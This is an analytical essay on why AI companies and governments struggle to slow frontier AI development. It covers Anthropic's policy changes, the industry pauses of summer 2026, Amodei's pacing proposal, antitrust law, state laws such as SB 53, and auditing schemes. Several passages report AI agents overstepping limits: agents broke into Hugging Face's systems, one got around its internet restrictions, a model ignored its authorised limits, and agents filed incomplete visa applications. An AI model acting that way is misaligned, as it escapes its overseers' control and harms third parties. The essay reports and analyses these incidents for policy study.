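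Anthropic justified the revision by arguing that its restraint might protect nobody, because the danger would move to other companies, as emissions do in carbon leakage. It said this had not yet happened, so it loosened its promise because of what rivals might do. The revision supports the free-riding account, although Anthropic did not argue that it could leave the precautions to others.

Competition was only one reason for the change. In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest protections might also be impossible for one company to provide. A company that had promised them would then have had to revise its policy even without rivals, but that doesn't explain why the new commitments depend on having a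 lead over rivals. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

OpenAI had already reserved a similar option in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies have moved their thresholds under competitive pressure, but it cites no source for the figure.

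Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some no longer believe safety promises from any AI company. That loss of trust could make cooperation harder even among companies that would prefer to be careful.

The early history of Anthropic's policy is more encouraging. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections, mainly against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons, without waiting for a law or a treaty. But it says the cost was reasonable, and Barrett's theory would predict wide support for promises that require little.

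### Employees ask for brakes

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

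The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports on a statement whose central claim is that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is a collective-action problem. Some signatories decide how fast their companies go, so they should know about this pressure. But signing required little of them, and blaming competition is convenient for anyone who would rather not slow down.

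They also disagreed about what to do. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he considered a planned slowdown better than a panicked one.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Some companies had by then begun to slow down without a joint agreement. During a test in July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and slowing other development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), one of these pauses lasted two weeks. The company delayed its largest planned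 training run until 28 August.

Anthropic's models had been involved in similar but less severe incidents. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped running its own, and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

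These pauses refute the claim that no company will slow down unless its rivals do. They count less against the weaker claim that companies do too little, because each company had its own reasons to stop. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim that could sue, and another attack could have brought investigations and frightened off customers. A model that ignores its limits is also a worse product, since a bank would hesitate to connect it to customers' accounts. A company keeps most of the benefit of fixing such faults, just as each country in the ten-country example gains enough from its first unit of abatement to cover the cost.

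The pauses might have lasted longer if the companies had considered the risk to everyone else, but nobody can observe how much longer. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released new models the same month. It is also unclear whether Anthropic paused because OpenAI had, since Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He didn't propose to stop training,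 but to move in three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, and look for ways to verify it.

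Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Restraint in the pause game depends on each company's confidence that its rivals are also holding back, and outsiders who can see the rivals' training runs could provide that confidence.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two of work could now greatly reduce the risk.

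Amodei also thinks that restraint can benefit a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. A good reputation with recruits is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because it benefits only the companies that earn it. It probably works best for practices that recruits can see and that cost little compared with the value of good staff. It is probably not enough to make a company give up a year's progress, and Amodei wants legislation as well.

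OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised evaluators the same employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds advanced models, wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release would reduce misuse by customers but not the risk of a model getting out of control during training.

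The companies had agreed to let people monitor them, which is a smaller concession than slowing down. TechRadar objected in September that none of them had named a model it would delay as a result.

### Antitrust law and the charge of a cartel

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to produce less as illegal, whatever its purpose. If the agreement is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. If judges saw a joint promise to slow AI development as a bare agreement, they would be unlikely to accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering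 would endanger the public.

The companies would face less antitrust risk if they funded safety research jointly and each set its own timetable, but the agreement would then no longer commit them to slowing down. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, so Amodei has asked for government mediation or a narrow exemption. Antitrust law does not stop a company from delaying its own model, so a company that never does so cannot use the law as an excuse.

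Courts have good reason to be suspicious of an agreement between companies to slow AI, because it could protect the public and also give the companies the joint cut in output that Olson thought competitive firms could rarely achieve. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such an agreement would let them spend less on training without fear that a rival would overtake them, while regulation kept out newcomers. US Vice President JD Vance said that companies asking for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

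A company can profit from a rule that the public also needs, as DuPont may have done from the limits on CFCs. The accusation of acting as a cartel also fits a joint slowdown better than a delay by one company, which lets its rivals get ahead. The effect on newcomers depends on how a law is written. Amodei's proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small firm would be exempt until it became a serious competitor.

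The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says it takes no money from AI companies. But the magazine points out that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's payment to Accenture seems more worrying, because the factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors.

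### What the companies had done by December

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that a rival or a spy would need to copy it, and to make the model behave more reliably as intended. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it.

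Self-interest could explain this delay, though less easily than it explains the summer pauses. Model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable assets, so better security protects the company as well as the public. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, and investors might punish a delay or value a reputation for care. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, so the model may not arrive a full six weeks late. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow.

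After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow longer. The table compares Anthropic's own steps with the law Amodei wants.

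| | Anthropic's own steps | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps to improve its successors | 14 days | 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | At Anthropic | At every frontier company |
| Who can stop unsafe training | The company | A public authority |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is about a fifth as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei would impose on everyone. Free-riding theory predicts such a gap, though Amodei calls Anthropic's wait an experiment and a first step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months,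 close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, but at least one large rival doesn't seem to have slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, says that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Only two weeks have passed since the last of those releases, so it is too soon to say whether any other company will follow Anthropic's November delay.

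Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects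 to deepen the relationships over time.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an arrangement in which Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, whereas the FAA didn't know about Boeing's simulator test.

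Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of employee-like access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says much the same of Anthropic, and attributes the shortfall partly to companies' need to protect trade secrets. The evaluators are also less independent than the reformed auditors in Gujarat, because the AI companies choose them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions about development, which the companies still make.

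### Who can overrule management

Shareholders are poorly placed to protect the public from a company that moves too fast, because they may profit from its speed. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore given some power over their boards to people who are supposed to serve a wider purpose.

OpenAI began as a non-profit, whose board also controlled the business that sells ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission, so they could in principle put safety ahead of profit. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom had a large share sale approaching, threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

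Safety may not have been the main reason OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it hadn't arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board had a common principal-agent problem, because it depended on Altman for the information it needed to oversee him. In either case, the board had the legal power to remove him but not enough support to keep him out.

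In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the non-profit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. However, most of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would be checking decisions they had helped make. The committee is not publicly known to have blocked a release that management wanted.

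The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company. In 2023, Anthropic said they would gain the power to choose a majority of its board, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees could therefore advise against weakening a promise to pause but couldn't veto the change, though they could later replace directors they had chosen. Nothing public suggests that they have ever overruled management.

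Employees often know more than directors or evaluators, but they can lose their jobs for speaking out. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in a public letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, The Hill reported. They asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism, to allow anonymous reports to regulators and the public, and not to retaliate, according to Engadget. OpenAI had recently disbanded a team working on how to control future AI systems. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises that its agreements won't prevent staff from raising safety concerns in public, and provides for anonymous reports within the company.

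Some employees have resigned in protest. The Business Times reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the industry's disregard for AI risk shortly before Amodei published his September essay. His resignation may have added to the pressure on Amodei, but Amodei gives other reasons in the essay.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they feared that the company was retreating from its promise on evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The dismissals alone don't prove retaliation, but they could make other employees more cautious about what they tell an evaluator. A threat to leave en masse is much more powerful than a few resignations, but when OpenAI's employees successfully made that threat in 2023, they were trying to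 bring back their chief executive rather than slow him down.

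## The record of AI legislation and international talks

A company that won't slow down alone might accept a law that slows its rivals too. But legislators can also be reluctant to act alone, because companies may leave a state that regulates AI strictly for a more lenient one. A state could also free-ride on another state whose rules protect everybody.

Several governments have legislated anyway. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before the United States had any comparable law. California passed SB 53, a law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), in September 2025. New York followed in December, and Illinois in 2026 with a requirement for outside audits. New York looks least like a free rider, because it could have had most of the benefit of California's law without passing its own. A developer that writes a safety plan to satisfy California is unlikely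 to write a worse one for New Yorkers.

A strict law is also less likely to drive companies away if it covers them based on where their customers are. The EU's AI Act covers any company that sells a model in the EU, so a company can escape it only by giving up its customers there.

But some governments have retreated. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) had already described the EU as retreating because of industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. The delay also didn't affect the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, so it is weak evidence about how the EU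 treats catastrophic risks. Britain fits the idea of competition between governments better. Its government promised to regulate AI but, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, has concentrated on attracting American investment.

### Telling free riding from domestic conflict

Free riding and domestic conflict often predict the same behaviour. California has more to lose than most states if AI companies leave, and those companies have more influence there than anywhere else. If its legislators regulate AI lightly, either could be the reason.

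As with climate policy, we can learn more from the timing of a law, which may follow other governments' commitments, or may instead follow an election or a change in what the affected companies will accept.

Companies' responses to a national law also help explain why they opposed a state one. A company that worries only about domestic rivals should welcome a strict national rule that binds them all. If it opposes that rule too, it either dislikes the cost or fears foreign competitors.

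### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. An analysis for the California Legislature lists its main duties. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to an outside audit. A California State Assembly committee called an amended version "a strong framework for effective oversight".

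OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. After winning some amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* describes a fierce campaign against the bill involving 165 companies and organisations. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

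Newsom's main stated reason for the veto was that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of the danger they posed (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Michigan Public (2024) reports that he also thought strict rules could burden the state's companies in a global AI race. But Legal Dive quotes him as writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", provided it rested on evidence.

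Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. The table shows what he had to give up.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53, mid-2025 draft | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards before training | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
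| New liability for harm | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost (first violation) | $10 million | $1 million |

For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $1 million. The law's main duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a single fine cannot exceed 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

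The audits have the best-documented history. A committee of the California State Assembly added them because a group of experts appointed by Newsom had recommended outside assessments, and delayed the requirement until 2030 so that enough auditors could set up in business. By September the bill's supporters had dropped the audits, along with other provisions, "to address opposition concerns", according to a later analysis for the Assembly. Wiener had already given up on liability. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes him ending a message about the bill with the words "No liability".

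SB 53 still does more than the companies' voluntary promises. As Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out, large developers must follow the safety policies they publish. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But each company writes its own policy and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and its reasons. So in February 2026 the law didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which required little that the company wasn't already doing.

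Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, but that can't have been decisive in his veto. He later signed SB 53, which also selects models by training computation and exempts small companies from most duties. In his defence, a poorly chosen threshold does less damage when the duties it triggers are light. The main obstacle would still be the burden on companies.

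Waiting for other governments to act explains the governor's change of mind even less well. Between the veto and the signing, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Both events should have made a governor worried about competition more reluctant to sign. The bill itself had changed far more than the situation abroad.

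New York's bill became milder in a similar way. The legislature's version had fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $3 million and brought the law closer to California's.

### Attempts to override the states

AI companies that operate nationwide can fairly complain about the number of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this figure rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A single national law could also stop states from undercutting one another.

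If that were the purpose of overriding state laws, we would expect a strong national standard to replace them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws without such a standard, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

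A bipartisan House draft in June came closer to a real exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws for three years, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that it would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. In July its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reports.

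In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep any state law stricter than the federal one in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Nothing comparable had changed in China since July. The summer's AI incidents may also have influenced her, but the timing fits an explanation based on domestic conflict much better than one based on waiting for a rival.

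Party affiliation doesn't fully explain what happens to AI bills. In Utah, where Republicans hold a majority in the legislature, the Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

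Colorado abandoned its broad 2024 AI law under pressure from lawsuits by Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced the law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two groups backed by AI money spent more than $110 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when the article was published.

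| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winning candidates for Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence that its spending worked, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without it. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans the networks backed lost.

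Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so his defeat is a less clear warning to other legislators than it might seem. Leading the Future also lost a donor over the victory when Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI's employees protested.

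Even winning candidates didn't always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it supported most heavily, called for federal guardrails.

Voters also seem to care more about AI than they did in 2025, when hardly anyone named it as the country's main problem. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. But data centres raise local worries about electricity and land, so some of those voters may have had no view on catastrophic risk.

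Political donations may do more to block laws than to elect candidates. Democrats will have 56 of the 60 Senate votes a bill usually needs, so opponents of AI regulation can lose most of their races and still block a bill in the Senate or persuade the president to veto it. Donating to a legislator in a safe seat makes sense as a way to be heard.

Under Olson's theory, we would expect large gifts from people with a great deal at stake, such as Brockman and Andreessen, and almost no money from voters who want stricter rules. Most of Public First's money also came from the technology world, including people at Anthropic, which might profit from rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The company itself gave millions to a non-profit linked to the group, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

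By Carpenter's standard, none of this election spending amounts to capture, because policy didn't move the donors' way. It mostly looks like ordinary advocacy with unusually large donations. One allegation is more serious, because voters can't judge advocacy properly if they don't know who is paying for it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

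The removal of audits from SB 53 comes closer to regulatory capture. The state's experts had recommended outside assessments, legislators moved from that advice towards the opponents' position, and an official document gives the opposition as the reason. This evidence doesn't show that the public needed the audits, or that legislators gave in to pressure rather than being persuaded. The audits might have achieved little, because auditors were inexperienced and the market for their services hardly existed.

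### Who hires the auditor

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way to create the missing auditors. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that write their own rules settle questions of value that voters should decide. In their scheme, a government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator, which can set rules, inspect and impose penalties. The government audits the regulators and can withdraw their licences.

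Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage better methods. A private regulator of banks might, for example, build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, as factories in Gujarat did when they picked their own pollution auditors.

The government's checks are meant to prevent this, and they should work where results are frequent. If banks under one regulator let through 1,000 frauds per million transactions and banks under another let through 2,000, the government will soon notice. But it could learn almost nothing from ten years without a catastrophe about which regulator was stricter. To find out, it would have to repeat some of the safety tests itself, and so would need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to bring in from outside. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets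 won't suit every circumstance.

California and Illinois both passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a voluntary version of a regulatory market, in which developers certified by a licensed private body would have gained some protection from lawsuits. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek an easy certificate. Another California bill, AB 1405, began as a plan to register AI auditors with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. A compulsory audit like Illinois's prevents a company from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but a company that can choose its auditor can still look for a lenient one.

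The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

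| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineers who repeat a fifth of the readings |
| Hadfield and Clark's proposal | The company, from licensed regulators | The company | The government |
| White House accord | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that publicly promised an audit but didn't carry one out might still face a charge of deceiving consumers.

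If AI companies are in an assurance game, a voluntary agreement could work without penalties. But each company would need to know that the others were keeping their promises, and under the accord, auditors report to each company's own directors. The accord means more change for the other four companies than for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had outside evaluators by mid-November.

The companies have since agreed on dates by which each will hire an outside auditor (31 December 2026) and adopt minimum internal standards (31 January 2027), according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord also says that turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Such a law could keep the audits but have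 someone other than the companies hire the auditors.

### Power without interest

In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written for Just Security while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued that regulation is generally weak because those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. AI research has moved from universities to companies, which profit from releasing stronger models. Governments fear that strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere, and international bodies are bad at solving collective-action problems, as the climate talks have shown.

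Chesterman's argument describes small countries well. A government with no AI companies can't inspect a laboratory in California, and it may have too few customers to make a developer obey its rules. The argument fits California less well, because the state had more power over the leading developers than almost any other government and still passed a law. But the companies could accept that law, which fits his wider point. He also treated a country's interest as fairly fixed, but an election can change what a legislature wants in a day.

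He proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which spreads peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for promises not to build weapons. He acknowledged that this would be difficult because AI is harder to define and easier to hide than nuclear material, and because governments negotiated the nuclear agency when people still remembered Hiroshima.

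### Does reform need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues take that last point further in a paper for the think tank Chatham House, arguing that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models and training methods. In their view, better summits won't solve either problem, but a disaster might, just as Chernobyl led to nuclear safety agreements and the 2008 financial crisis led to stricter rules for banks.

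These examples show that reform can follow a crisis, not that it requires one. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception. Governments agreed to limit CFCs before most of the cancers they feared had occurred, but after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 had alarmed them. The laws in Europe, California and New York also came before any AI disaster. These laws don't refute Wilkinson and colleagues' claim, which is about binding agreements between countries.

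The incidents of summer 2026 are a small test of the paper, which came out in March, before they happened. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US government website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Washington responded with the accord and a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its head, Jay Clayton, says it is considering compulsory incident reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the task force has 120 days to report, so its report is due by 1 February 2027.

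The incidents also came before a new US-China dialogue on AI, which the two governments announced in late September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it aimed to share ways of testing advanced models, keep humans in control and create a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. This extends a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, made without an AI crisis to prompt it, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

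Neither government has agreed to slow development or admit inspectors. A warning channel benefits both sides and commits them to little, so they don't have to overcome the incentive to cheat. Within five months of Chernobyl, countries had two binding conventions ready to sign, one on early warning of accidents and one on helping after them. Almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, there is no binding international agreement and no new federal law in the United States.

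Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that the incidents were too small, since nobody died and the companies contained the damage. That is reasonable, but their claim is hard to test unless someone says in advance how large a crisis has to be. The incidents may yet have their main effect through voters and the new Congress, which would take longer than the sudden opening the paper describes.

American chip policy also casts doubt on the idea that rivalry with China is the main obstacle. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. A government intent on winning a race would be unlikely to sell its rival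 the best equipment it could. Supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Still, Nvidia had a great deal to gain, and it seems to have had more influence than the theory of a race between two governments would predict.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare before a disaster by drafting treaties, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable and setting up communication channels between officials and between experts, so that they don't have to improvise in an emergency. The US-China warning channel is a modest step of this kind. Such preparation is useful only if the crisis leaves governments able to act.
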